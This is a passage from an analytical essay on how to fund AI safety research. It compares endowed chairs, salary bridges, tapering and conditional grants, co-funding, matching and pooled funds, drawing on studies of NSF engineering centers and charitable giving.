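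Defenders of university posts reply that a professor creates other people who know the question. Doctoral students write theses on it, courses introduce it to newcomers, and colleagues become curious enough to join in. The best evidence comes from alumni. FHI's former staff and students spread its ideas much further than the institute could have, and Yale's center for nonprofit research had a similar influence on its field after its activities shrank. Courses may also outlast a grant, as staff at the universities in NIH's BUILD program expected theirs to.

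But most of FHI's influence came from temporary staff and visitors, whom it paid for with large grants. A professor on hard money may have only one or two doctoral students at a time, and often needs outside grants to pay for them. If nobody funds those students, the professor has a strong reason to move to a better-funded subject. A small continuing fund for students might therefore do more to sustain research on a question than a higher salary for the professor.

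Spreading the money across professors at different universities also makes it more likely that someone keeps working on the question. Suppose each professor has a 5 percent chance every year of abandoning it. After ten years, the chance that a given professor is still working on it is about 60 percent. The chance that at least one is still working on it is 84 percent with two professors and about 94 percent with three. The 5 percent is a guess, and the calculation assumes that each professor decides independently. If the question becomes unfashionable or another group solves it, they may all leave together. Still, three salary bridges would cost $1.8 million, less than a quarter of the price of one endowed $300,000 chair.

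A funder can also write the subject into the terms of a chair, but this creates the opposite danger of fixing the subject too narrowly. Few people in 2016 could have named the alignment questions that mattered in 2026. Within a decade, a university with a chair for a narrow technical problem could be obliged to keep hiring experts in something that no longer matters. "The safety of advanced AI" is probably narrow enough. In a subject that broad, the freedom to change direction is an advantage, because the professor is best placed to notice when a question has become pointless and can stop working on it without losing a salary.

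### Slow hiring, overhead, computing and pay

Universities hire slowly. American departments usually advertise in the fall for posts that start the following fall, so a grant that arrives in January may not bring a new professor until 20 months later, which is more than 40 percent of a four-year program. Rules about qualifications can delay a hire further or prevent it. Sandberg recalls that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose main discipline wasn't philosophy, and that it had trouble hiring anyone without a conventional academic background. Many good alignment researchers have no PhD, and a university may be unable to give them an academic post, whether the money is temporary or permanent.

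Most universities also take a share of each grant for overhead, which pays for buildings, libraries and administration. The rate varies by university and funder. At 15 percent on top of direct costs, the invented program pays $300,000 a year on its $2 million budget, nearly twice the $160,000 that a sponsor charging 8 percent would keep. At 50 percent it pays $1 million. The university may provide offices and legal services in return, and can spend some of the overhead to keep a program going, as one of the BUILD universities did. A funder that refuses to pay any overhead gives administrators one more reason to see the program as a cost.

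Permanent salaries don't pay for computing. If the holder of an endowed chair needs $100,000 of computing a year, the funder has to add $2.5 million to the endowment at a 4 percent payout, which raises the total for the $300,000 post to $10 million. Nobody can sensibly predict a researcher's computing needs for the next thirty years. Even when the salary is permanent, short grants suit this cost better because they can rise or fall with the work. A theorist or a mathematician may need much less computing, so their subjects are easier for a university to keep.

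Pay is a harder problem. Ough notes that FHI had to pay new hires on Oxford's salary scale, however much money its donors offered. AI companies have no such limit, and several people who did important safety work at FHI later joined them, including Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Job security will persuade some researchers to stay at a university, especially those who want to teach or to criticize the companies freely, but others will accept a permanent post and resign two years later.

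When someone hired through a salary bridge resigns, the department keeps the post and may give it to another field, which would undo most of what the bridge achieved. When the holder of an endowed chair resigns, the university keeps the money, and if the gift names AI safety as the chair's subject, it can spend that money only on a successor who works on AI safety.

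## Multi-year, conditional and tapering grants

Most alignment researchers have no permanent post, so how long they can work on a question depends largely on what their funder has promised to pay, and when. A funder can choose among five arrangements or combine several in one grant. The arrangements differ in who loses if the research disappoints, the funder's priorities change, or no other donor appears.

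| Arrangement | What the funder promises | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year grant | A fixed sum covering two or more years | The funder, which keeps paying even if it loses interest |
| Conditional tranche | Part of a grant, payable only if the program meets stated conditions | The program, which may never get money it had hoped to spend |
| Tapering grant | Yearly payments that fall on a schedule known in advance | Both: the funder commits for longer, and the program must replace a growing share |
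| Renewal | Nothing, until the funder has considered a new request | The program, which may face a refusal or a delay |
| Exit grant | A last payment, announced as the last | Mostly the program, though the funder pays for some of its search for new money |

A one-year grant with a possible renewal leaves nearly all the risk with the researchers, who are least able to bear it. A longer grant moves some of that risk to the funder, but making a tranche conditional returns part of it to the researchers.

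### The same $8 million over four years or six

The invented program costs $2 million a year. Its funder could pay the $8 million in four equal parts, or pay in full for two years and then taper for four more (all figures in millions of dollars):

| Year | Flat grant | Others must pay | Tapering grant | Others must pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
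| 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Total | 8.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Six years of work cost $12 million, so others have to provide $4 million either way. With the flat grant, the program needs $2 million from them at once in year five, more than twice the average grant that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made in 2025. With the taper, it needs $400,000 in year three, which one or two smaller funders could provide, and that amount grows by another $400,000 each year.

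The disadvantage is that fundraising has to start much earlier. If new funders take 8 to 20 months to decide, as the NIH process does, the program must apply between month 4 and month 16 to have money by month 24. In month 4 it may still be hiring. The funder could instead pay in full for three years and then pay $1.2 million, $0.6 million and $0.2 million. This would give the team another year to produce results, but the first funding gap would be $800,000.

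The two schedules also fail differently. Suppose the program raises only half of what it needs from others, or nothing at all:

| Outside money raised | Flat grant: budget in years 3 to 6 | Tapering grant: budget in years 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 |
| Half | 2.0, 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 |
| None | 2.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 |

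If no other donor appears, both schedules buy the same amount of work. The flat grant keeps the whole team together for four years, and then everyone leaves. The taper forces the first job cuts after two years, but in year six it still pays for one researcher and one other staff member, with $50,000 left over. A funder should prefer the flat grant if the research needs eight people working closely together, and the taper if one person could continue the work until interest in the question returns.

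With a taper, the funder also learns sooner whether anyone else values the work. However, if the funder chose the program's question because others neglected it, a lack of other donors in month 24 is weak evidence against the program.

### Engineering centers after their government grants ended

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has tapered its funding for Engineering Research Centers, where university researchers and companies work together on large engineering problems. The ERC Association's *NSF Program Management* describes payments that rose from about $2.5 million to $4.2 million a year over eight years and then fell in the last two. Support ended after eleven years, or after ten for centers that began in 1998 or later. To win renewal in the sixth year, a center had to submit a plan for supporting itself.

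*Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) surveyed the directors of the 33 centers that had "graduated," meaning they had reached the end of their NSF support. Twenty-six answered a short questionnaire, and 14 of the 19 who received a longer one answered that too.

Of the 33 centers, 27 (82 percent) still operated. More than 80 percent of the centers that replied had less funding than before, as did over 70 percent of those still open. A few very large centers raised mean funding to about $6 million a year, while the median was about $2 million. Funding ranged from $300,000 to $50 million. By comparison, the 21 centers that NSF still supported in 2009 averaged $7.6 million each from all sources.

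"Still operating" covers very different outcomes. Four of the 27 had become larger institutes, consortia or university departments, while two had shrunk to one or two faculty members. One of the six that no longer existed, at MIT, had merged into a successor center that was still running.

The 82 percent also combines old centers with recent ones. Williams and Lewis list the starting date of nearly every center, which makes it possible to separate them:

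| Center began | Graduated | Still operating in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| 1990 or later | 19 | 19 (100%) |

NSF funding had ended by 2000 for all the older centers, so 57 percent is a better guide to survival after a decade or more. The later centers may not have had time to fail.

Williams and Lewis suggest another possible reason. Many of the earliest centers spent their last years applying for a second NSF award instead of looking for other support. Nine centers tried this and three succeeded. About half of the six that failed thought the attempt had reduced industry's support for them. Later centers understood that their chances were poor and looked elsewhere sooner. A program may therefore be worse off when renewal is unlikely than when the funder has ruled it out.

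Fundamental research was among the activities most at risk when centers lost NSF money. Centers had used that money for things other sponsors rarely paid for, including long-term research, equipment maintenance and undergraduate students. Directors reported that companies valued fundamental research but generally wouldn't fund it, and most centers took on more short-term, applied projects. Yet only a few directors said that their center's fundamental research across disciplines had declined. Other federal agencies may have replaced some of the money, or directors may have been reluctant to report a decline in the work they cared about most.

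Three-quarters of the directors thought NSF had been too optimistic about centers supporting themselves. Most (60 percent) agreed that ten years was long enough to establish a center, but they objected to the sudden end of funding. Although the grant tapered, payments fell for only two years after eight years of growth, and centers had built their staff and programs around the larger sums.

The centers also lost prestige. Companies asked why NSF was abandoning research that was supposed to be so good, and some of their representatives found it harder to justify paying for membership. Alignment programs will hear the same question from prospective donors. A funder can answer it by publishing the funding schedule when it makes the first grant, so that donors don't mistake the planned end for a loss of confidence.

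None of this shows that the taper helped, because Williams and Lewis had no comparison group of centers whose money stopped all at once. They relied on directors' accounts of their own centers and had little information about the less successful ones. The centers that graduated were also a selected group, since according to the ERC Association, 8 of the 64 centers that operated between 1985 and 2014 failed a renewal review and NSF phased them out early.

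Engineering centers also had far more sources of funding than an alignment program would. In 2009, NSF provided only 41 percent of the funding of the centers it still supported. Other federal agencies provided 28 percent, universities 12 percent and industry 11 percent. The invented program, by contrast, receives all of its money from one funder. After graduation, centers could raise membership fees, license patents and charge companies to use their laboratories. A group working on alignment theory has little to license and no laboratory, and fewer public agencies fund its field than fund engineering.

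### How grant length affects research

Funders often hope that longer grants will encourage researchers to take more risks. Myers and Tham tested this in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of 4,175 American professors. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of random size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years), then picked the two most important changes it would allow from a list of five that included "pursue riskier projects" and "increase speed."

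Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed. On the survey's estimates, doubling a grant's length reduces the share who choose speed by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 36 percent. Longer grants increased risk-taking only among professors with tenure. Myers and Tham suggest that professors without tenure still face the deadline of their next performance evaluation, which a longer grant doesn't move.

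The professors also cared much more about money than time. On average they would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to have an extra year to spend the rest. Researchers in a seeded program would probably give up much more, because their jobs usually end with the grant. Most of the professors still have a job when a grant ends, and only about $25,000 of their average salary of about $157,000 came from grants. Their preferences are therefore probably a poor guide to whether a seeded program should stretch $8 million over six years.

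The survey measured what people said they would do, and only about 3 percent of those invited completed it. Still, its main conclusion is plausible. Realistic changes in a grant's length or size had small effects on researchers' stated plans, and Myers and Tham think grant design has more influence on who applies. If so, a longer grant might help an alignment program mainly by attracting people who would not leave a secure job for a one-year contract.

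Evidence from biology is more favorable to long support. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. HHMI appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change projects freely. Its scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, which suggests that they took more risks.

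HHMI also gave its scientists detailed feedback and unusual freedom, so the study can't show how much the length of the appointments contributed. Its scientists were already tenured or on the tenure track, which makes them most like the group in which Myers and Tham found an effect. These two studies give little reason to expect that a longer grant alone would lead researchers on soft money to do bolder work.

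Longer grants help more clearly by avoiding interruptions. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, studied labs whose NIH renewals arrived late. From three months before the gap to a year after it, these labs spent 50 percent less overall, and over 90 percent less in the worst month. Most of the reduction was in payments to employees. If the invented program reacted the same way, it would spend about $1.25 million less over those 15 months, even if the renewal eventually arrived.

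Having other grants softened the effect, consistent with Tham and colleagues' findings. A single funder can provide some of this protection by splitting a program's funding into two grants that end in different years. A late renewal would then threaten half the salaries instead of all of them.

### Three large grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving has made most of its grants over $20 million for AI safety and other catastrophic risks in 2026. Three show how the terms can vary:

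| Grantee | Amount | Period | Average per year | Announced condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | No end date announced | Unknown | $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | 2 years | More than $35 million | None |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | $22.7 million | None |

Coefficient Giving explains that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. It also expects new donors to enter the field and wants organizations to be ready to use the new funding well. The grants are therefore partly a bet on future donors. If those donors come late, Redwood and Epoch could both be seeking very large sums within about a year of each other.

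According to Resolution, $108 million of its grant is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs." The condition keeps Coefficient Giving from tying up money for researchers Resolution can't hire, as happened with much of FHI's largest grant.

The drawback of a hiring condition is that it gives Resolution more money for adding researchers whose salaries it must fund later. But a condition based on research results would probably be worse, because Resolution's staff shouldn't lose a third of their budget for reporting that alignment is very hard.

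Redwood develops ways to use AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to cause harm. Its grant is large but short. Anyone it hires in the second year will have less than 12 months of guaranteed salary, unless Redwood saves some of the money or Coefficient Giving renews the grant early.

Epoch's three-year grant is better for planning. The $22.7 million it received in October 2026 is a third of the total, so Coefficient Giving seems to be paying in yearly installments. Epoch's funding will probably drop sharply when they end. To replace $22.7 million a year, its other donors would have to give about twenty times as much as they have since the start of 2025. Epoch could also cut spending or earn more from clients, but a taper would reveal the shortfall while Epoch still had time to respond.

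None of the three announcements mentions a taper. Coefficient Giving may intend to renew all three grants, in which case falling payments would only slow groups it wants to expand. Tapers suit a funder that has already decided to leave, or that wants a program to stop depending on it.

### Notice and exit grants

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy directed. In June 2024 it announced that it would withdraw from a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It had told the most directly affected grantees before the announcement, but the withdrawal came sooner than some grantees had expected.

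Good Ventures stressed that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Its leaders, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision because they had expanded into too many subjects and no longer had the time and energy to engage with all of them. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) apologized to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's failure to anticipate it.

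Good research doesn't protect a program from this kind of withdrawal. The people who decided to stop funding the work were not the ones who knew it best. Although 5 percent is a small share of the foundation's giving, a program in one of those sub-causes could lose all its funding. A good relationship with a program officer is therefore a poor substitute for a written commitment.

Funders can also reverse their decisions. In June 2024, Good Ventures declined to support research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration, but by October 2025 it was open to funding it. A team that lost its main funder in June 2024 would have needed about 16 months of funding to keep going until then.

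An exit grant can provide some of that time. In July 2024, a month after the announcement, Good Ventures awarded $423,500 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy organization, for work on AI safety (Good Ventures, *Foundation for American Innovation*, 2024). Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* describes the award as operational support following a June 2023 grant. The timing suggests a link with the withdrawal, but neither funder's description mentions one.

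The earlier grant was probably the $552,500 described in Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy*. If that money lasted the 13 months until the exit grant, the exit grant would pay for about ten more months at the same rate. HHMI is more generous. Azoulay and colleagues report that HHMI funds scientists for another two years after deciding not to renew them, so they can look for other support without closing their labs.

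Suppose the funder of the invented program decides not to renew it when the four-year grant ends in month 48. How long the staff have to find new money depends on both notice and cash:

| Funder gives notice in | Exit grant | Time from notice to last salary |
|---|---|---|
| Month 46 | None | 2 months |
| Month 46 | $1 million | 8 months |
| Month 36 | None | 12 months |
| Month 36 | $1 million | 18 months |

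Giving notice ten months earlier costs the funder nothing, while an exit grant that bought the same ten months would cost about $1.67 million. But some researchers will start looking for jobs as soon as they hear, and the best may find new jobs first. The funder can limit this by announcing the exit grant together with the decision, so everyone knows how long their salary will last. Tham and colleagues found that short funding gaps did as much damage as long ones, so an exit grant that arrives a month after the old money runs out may come too late to keep the team.

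### Whether long grants protect weak research

A funder that has promised six years of funding may have to keep paying for poor work, and researchers who don't need to ask for money may become complacent. In AI safety, even good work can lose its value within two years as AI models change.

HHMI's record could be read as supporting this worry. The blog Nintil reports that HHMI renews more than 80 percent of its scientists, who receive a median of 16 years of support. Azoulay and colleagues found that the first review was lenient and that the second depended much more on performance, so a weak scientist could keep the funding for most of a decade. But the same system produced almost twice as many of the most-cited papers, so the extra failures seem acceptable.

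Weak research and bold research are also hard to tell apart early on. Azoulay and colleagues describe Mario Capecchi, who asked NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and urged him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammals, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He put most of his effort into it anyway and had strong evidence that it worked within four years. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. A strict review after 18 months might have ended the project. But cases like this get retold because they succeeded, and many other scientists may have ignored their reviewers and got nowhere.

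NSF's engineering centers show that a funder can support work for a decade and still stop paying for failures. Each center faced major reviews in its third and sixth years. Eight failed, and five others had to repeat the sixth-year review a year later to show that they had fixed serious problems. When one center that began in 1987 seemed to be ignoring the goals in its proposal, NSF paid only half of the next year's money and held the rest until the center changed its research plan.

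NSF also avoided punishing students for their directors' failures. When two of the first six centers failed their third-year reviews, it cut their funding by a third of the original amount in each of the next two years instead of ending it at once. If the invented program failed a review in month 24, the same schedule would provide about $1.33 million in year three and $0.67 million in year four, so the funder would spend $6 million in total instead of $8 million. Stopping immediately would save another $2 million, but all ten people would lose their jobs at the same time and might leave their last results unpublished.

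Reviews can also become a burden. According to the ERC Association's history, NSF's oversight grew too prescriptive, and directors told Williams and Lewis that the best thing about life after NSF funding was being free of the agency's reporting requirements and micromanagement. A program of ten people could spend several weeks a year writing reports.

For a small alignment program, one careful review is probably enough. The funder could guarantee two full years, review the work around month 18, and then either begin the four-year taper or wind the program down. It should say in advance what the reviewers will ask, such as whether the question still deserves attention and whether the team has learned something others can use, including that an approach doesn't work. Reviewers who demand positive results will push the team toward easier problems.

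A six-year grant with one review might even protect weak work less than six one-year grants do. The one-year grants require five renewal decisions, and a busy grantmaker may approve each one quickly because refusing takes more explanation. With the six-year grant, the same grantmaker could spend all of that time on the one review.

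## Co-funding agreed at the outset

In co-funding, two or more funders support one program on terms they have agreed with each other. If they agree before the program starts, it never has to rely on a single funder. With a tapering grant, a program has to look for new donors while the first funder's payments are already falling.

### Forms of co-funding

In a matching grant, a donor promises to add to other people's gifts at a fixed rate, up to a maximum. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) distinguishes this from seed money, which the donor gives regardless of what others do. A challenge grant is a fixed sum that the donor pays only if others give a stated amount. Fundraisers often call matching grants "challenge" grants too, so a program can't tell from the name alone what it has to do to get the money.

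Suppose the first funder offers up to $1 million toward one year of the invented alignment program, which costs $2 million. The program's total income for the year would be:

| First funder's offer | Others give $1 million | Others give $600,000 | Others give nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed money of $1 million | $2.0 million | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| One-to-one match, up to $1 million | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $0 |
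| Challenge grant of $1 million, if others give $1 million | $2.0 million | $0.6 million | $0 |

The offers are equally good if fundraising succeeds. If others give $600,000, then under the challenge grant the program can pay three researchers and nobody else.

A funder can also cap its share of a program's money. A cap of 50 percent of what the program actually receives works like a one-to-one match, since the funder can give only as much as everyone else does. A cap of 60 percent works like a match of $1.50 for every dollar others give. But if the cap is 60 percent of a planned $2 million budget, the funder can pay $1.2 million even when nobody else gives anything. A program should find out which kind of cap it has before it hires anyone.

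In a pooled fund, several funders combine their money, and one organization or panel chooses the grantees. A named successor is a funder that agrees in advance to take over at a set time, usually if certain conditions are met.

### Why funders wait for each other

Suppose the program needs at least $2 million to start, and two foundations could each pay half. Each foundation thinks the program is worth $1.5 million to its own goals. If both pay, each gets $500,000 more in value than it spent. If only one pays, it wastes $1 million. Neither wants to commit first without being sure the other will follow, so the program may go unfunded even though both want it.

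The economist James Andreoni found the same problem in a mathematical model of public fundraising campaigns. When a project needs more than any single donor would give, it can be rational for everyone to give nothing because everyone else is giving nothing. A large enough early gift breaks the deadlock by bringing the rest of the target within reach. Promising refunds if the campaign fails can also help, because donors no longer risk wasting their money. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) tested Andreoni's model in practice.

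A refund doesn't help when each foundation values the program enough to fund it alone. If each values it at $3 million, either would pay the full $2 million to save it and still come out $1 million ahead, but each would rather the other paid. Both then have a reason to hide their interest. In AI safety, a small foundation may assume that Coefficient Giving will pay for any good program, even when the program is trying to depend less on that funder. The funders have to negotiate their shares, and the one that values the program most will have the weakest bargaining position.

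### What a grant does to other income

A large grant can also reduce what a program raises elsewhere, which economists call crowding out. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) studied tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities, more than half of them in human services, and estimated that an extra $1,000 in government grants reduced private donations by $727.

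By this estimate, gifts fell because the charities cut their fundraising. Donors would have given $45 more if fundraising had stayed the same, but the charities cut it by $137 and lost $772 in gifts as a result. Counting the savings on fundraising, a charity ended up only $410 better off. When Andreoni and Payne left out some types of charity, however, donors' own withdrawal explained up to 30 percent of the crowding out, and reduced fundraising explained the rest.

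A new program has no donations to lose, but its leader may not apply to other funders in the first two years if everyone's salary is safe. Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to match part of a grant with new donations. A gentler condition for a seeded program would be a minimum number of serious applications to other funders each year, since the program controls how many it submits but not whether they succeed.

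Foundations may respond to government grants differently from individual donors. Andreoni and Payne (2013) studied more than 13,000 Canadian charities, whose tax filings separate individual gifts from money given by foundations and other charities. Government grants encouraged individuals to give more, apparently because they took a grant as a sign of quality, but directly crowded out 30 percent of the money from foundations and other charities. Andreoni and Payne think foundations already know how good a charity is, so they take a grant mainly as a sign that the charity needs their money less.

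The 30 percent figure isn't reliable. An earlier version of the study, *Crowding-Out Charitable Contributions in Canada* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011), covered about half as many charities and estimated 75 percent, but both versions found an effect in the same direction. A foundation that withdraws will probably spend the money on another charity, so the loss to charities as a whole may be small, but that doesn't help a funder who cares about one neglected question.

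The best comparison comes from Britain. Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, followed 5,071 applications for National Lottery grants, about 61 percent of which succeeded. The grants were typically around £139,000 and mostly paid for new activities. The researchers compared the incomes of successful and rejected charities before and after the decision, and checked their results on borderline applications. The Kellogg and BUILD studies had no such comparison.

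After winning a grant, charities with incomes of £10,000 to £100,000 had about 50 percent more total income than rejected applicants, and those with £100,000 to £1 million had about 20 percent more. Larger charities showed no clear effect, but the grants were small compared with their budgets.

For the smallest of these groups, each pound of grant money added almost exactly one pound to income over about five years, so the grants neither displaced other funding nor attracted more. Most of the increase had disappeared by the third year after the decision. For charities in the £100,000 to £1 million group, the estimate was £1.64 per pound, which was too imprecise to rule out a one-for-one increase. Among borderline cases in that group, income rose by only 48 pence per pound at first and by £1.11 over the whole period.

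Grants may have helped charities survive. After adjusting for differences between applicants, Andreoni and colleagues found that grant winners were about 27 percent less likely at any given time to stop reporting income, which can mean that a charity has closed. Without the adjustment, the difference could have been due to chance.

At $2 million a year, or roughly £1.5 million, the invented program would count among the larger charities in this study. But its grant pays for all its work, which makes its funding more like that of the smallest ones. A funder should expect such a grant to pay for the program's work, but shouldn't count on it to attract the next funder.

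### Seed money and matching in practice

List and Lucking-Reiley tested seed money by writing to 3,000 households in central Florida that had incomes above $70,000 and had given to charity before. They asked for help buying $3,000 computers for a new environmental policy center at the University of Central Florida. Each of six groups of 500 households had its own computer to fund. The letters said that the center had already raised 10, 33 or 67 percent of the price, and promised half the groups a refund if the campaign fell short.

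| Seed money | Households that gave | Average gift | Total from 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | $15.42 | $581 |
| 33% | 6.4% | $26.12 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 8.2% | $39.87 | $3,260 |

Raising the seed money from 10 to 67 percent brought in 5.6 times as much from the public. But across the two groups at each level, the additional $3,400 in seed money raised another $2,679, or 79 cents per extra dollar of seed money. Refunds increased donations by about 21 percent, through larger gifts rather than more donors.

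Karlan and List tested donation matching on 50,083 past donors to an American civil liberties organization. Two-thirds received a letter offering a match of one, two or three dollars for each dollar given. The offer increased the money raised per letter by 19 percent and the chance of giving by 22 percent. The two higher rates worked no better than one to one, so a donor who offered three to one would have paid three times as much for the same response. Nearly all the effect came from states that voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where the match raised 55 percent more per letter, so results may differ a lot between groups of donors.

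Other experiments that Karlan and List summarize give some reason to prefer seed money to matching. In one, with 3,000 letters to Sierra Club supporters, announcing seed money worked well and offering a one-to-one match worked less well, though the estimates were imprecise. In another, Zurich students who had been offered a match gave less afterwards than students who hadn't. A match may partly bring forward gifts people would have made anyway.

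### Applying this to a few large funders

The largest gift in the Florida experiment was $250, and Karlan and List left out anyone who had previously given more than $1,000. These donors were deciding whether to answer a letter. A foundation considering $500,000 a year for an alignment program will have staff read the research and talk to the team, and can ask the first funder about the program's weaknesses. Nobody should expect a foundation to give 5.6 times as much just because another funder has already paid two-thirds of the cost.

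A matching offer also gives large funders no reason to contribute if they believe the first funder would pay the full $2 million anyway. For the offer to work, the first funder has to be willing to let the program shrink if they don't contribute, which would be unpleasant to do to eight researchers who did nothing wrong.

The Canadian results are the closest evidence, but Andreoni and Payne's explanation assumes that foundations are well informed, and on a neglected question they may not be. Few people can judge the work, so a small foundation might treat a grant from a respected AI safety funder as a sign of quality, much as individual donors do. Another might conclude from the same grant that the program doesn't need its help. It is unclear which reaction is more common among AI safety funders, but the first funder can influence how others react by publishing exactly how much it will pay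 and how much it is leaving for other funders.

For a small program, I would provide seed money for the first two years, when a failed match would stop the work. I would then use a match or cap, once the team has results to show other funders.

### Counting funders by their shares

A program with one funder supplying 98 percent of its money and two supplying 1 percent each has three funders in name only. A better measure is the effective number of funders, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. With one funder the number is 1. If three funders provide 50, 25 and 25 percent:

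1 ÷ (0.50² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 1 ÷ 0.375 = 2.67

Three equal funders would give an effective number of 3. Epoch AI's published list of large donations since the start of 2025 gives only about 1.1, because 94 percent came from Coefficient Giving. METR's effective number must have been above 2 in 2024, because no source provided half of its revenue that year.

The effective number of funders does not account for whether they would leave together. If three funders each have a 20 percent chance of leaving and decide independently, the chance that all three leave is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If one event would drive all of them away, the chance approaches 20 percent.

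Even a partly shared risk makes losing all three funders much more likely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an event that makes all three leave, and each also has enough separate risk to bring its total to 20 percent. The chance of losing all three is then about 10.1 percent, more than twelve times what it would be if their risks were independent.

Having more funders also makes a program more likely to lose some of its money. If each funder independently has a 20 percent chance of leaving, a program with three funders has a 49 percent chance of losing at least one. Co-funding therefore makes sudden closure less likely but cuts more likely, which helps only if the program can work with fewer people.

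### The Alignment Project

The British-led Alignment Project is a pooled fund with 16 named backers. UK AISI lists these organizations:

| Type | Backers |
|---|---|
| Public agencies and research bodies | UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services |
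| Philanthropies and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

Not all co-funders contribute cash. The UK government invited partners to offer research grants, cloud computing or venture funding for startups. DIGIT reported that the support would include up to £5 million in computing credits, which are useful for experiments but can't be used to pay salaries.

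OpenAI's £5.6 million ($7.5 million) is about 21 percent of the £27 million total. The announcements don't give the other 15 backers' shares, so the list of 16 is weak evidence of a broad funding base. The effective number of funders would be 1.5 if one of the 15 supplied all the rest, and almost 12 if they split the rest equally.

In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it first screened short proposals for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team strength. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their plans with an assigned researcher, who had no part in the final assessment. A separate panel scored the full applications, and each funder could also score them by its own criteria before the final decisions. AISI later described the final stage as a review by experts and a moderation board.

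The fund also has an advisory board of seven, including Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* credits the board with leading the project but doesn't describe its role in choosing grantees.

A pool like this saves time for funders and applicants. It spared 16 funders from each reading more than 800 applications, and applicants from approaching every funder separately. But the same arrangement leaves one organization to decide whether there will be another round. When UK AISI concluded that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, grantees lost the single route they had expected to have to all 16 backers. They could still approach the backers separately, but would have to start again with each one.

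The grants are also short. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends a length of 6 to 24 months. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on its milestones, so a program spending $167,000 a month would need at least that much from elsewhere to get through its first month. Universities can easily advance the money, but a new nonprofit may need a second funder before it can accept the grant.

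### When someone else takes over the grantmaking

The AI Safety Fund is an example of a pooled fund whose manager closed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic partners: Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The companies and these partners together provided more than $10 million.

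According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over directly. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 grantees chosen from over 100 proposals. Together the 11, including Apollo Research and FAR.AI, received more than $5 million.

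The money survived the loss of its manager, unlike many projects at Open Collective Foundation. But an association of AI companies now manages money meant partly for independent tests of AI companies' models. The backers could have avoided this by naming another independent manager in the original agreement. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks, so a program on a long-term question should seek funding elsewhere.

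Open Philanthropy closed its grant program for university groups and handed responsibility for most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building organization. In its announcement, Open Philanthropy said it generally wanted to move small grant programs elsewhere but had previously had no clear candidate to take over this one. It thought Kairos had a strong team and could support student organizers more actively, and it stressed that its view of the groups' value hadn't changed.

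This gives student groups a new grantmaker, but whether it gives them a new funder depends on where Kairos gets the money, which Open Philanthropy didn't explain in its announcement. If Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supplies most of it, the effective number of funders is still close to 1, and the groups now depend on Kairos's decisions as well. They would gain a more attentive grantmaker but no protection against Coefficient Giving leaving the field.

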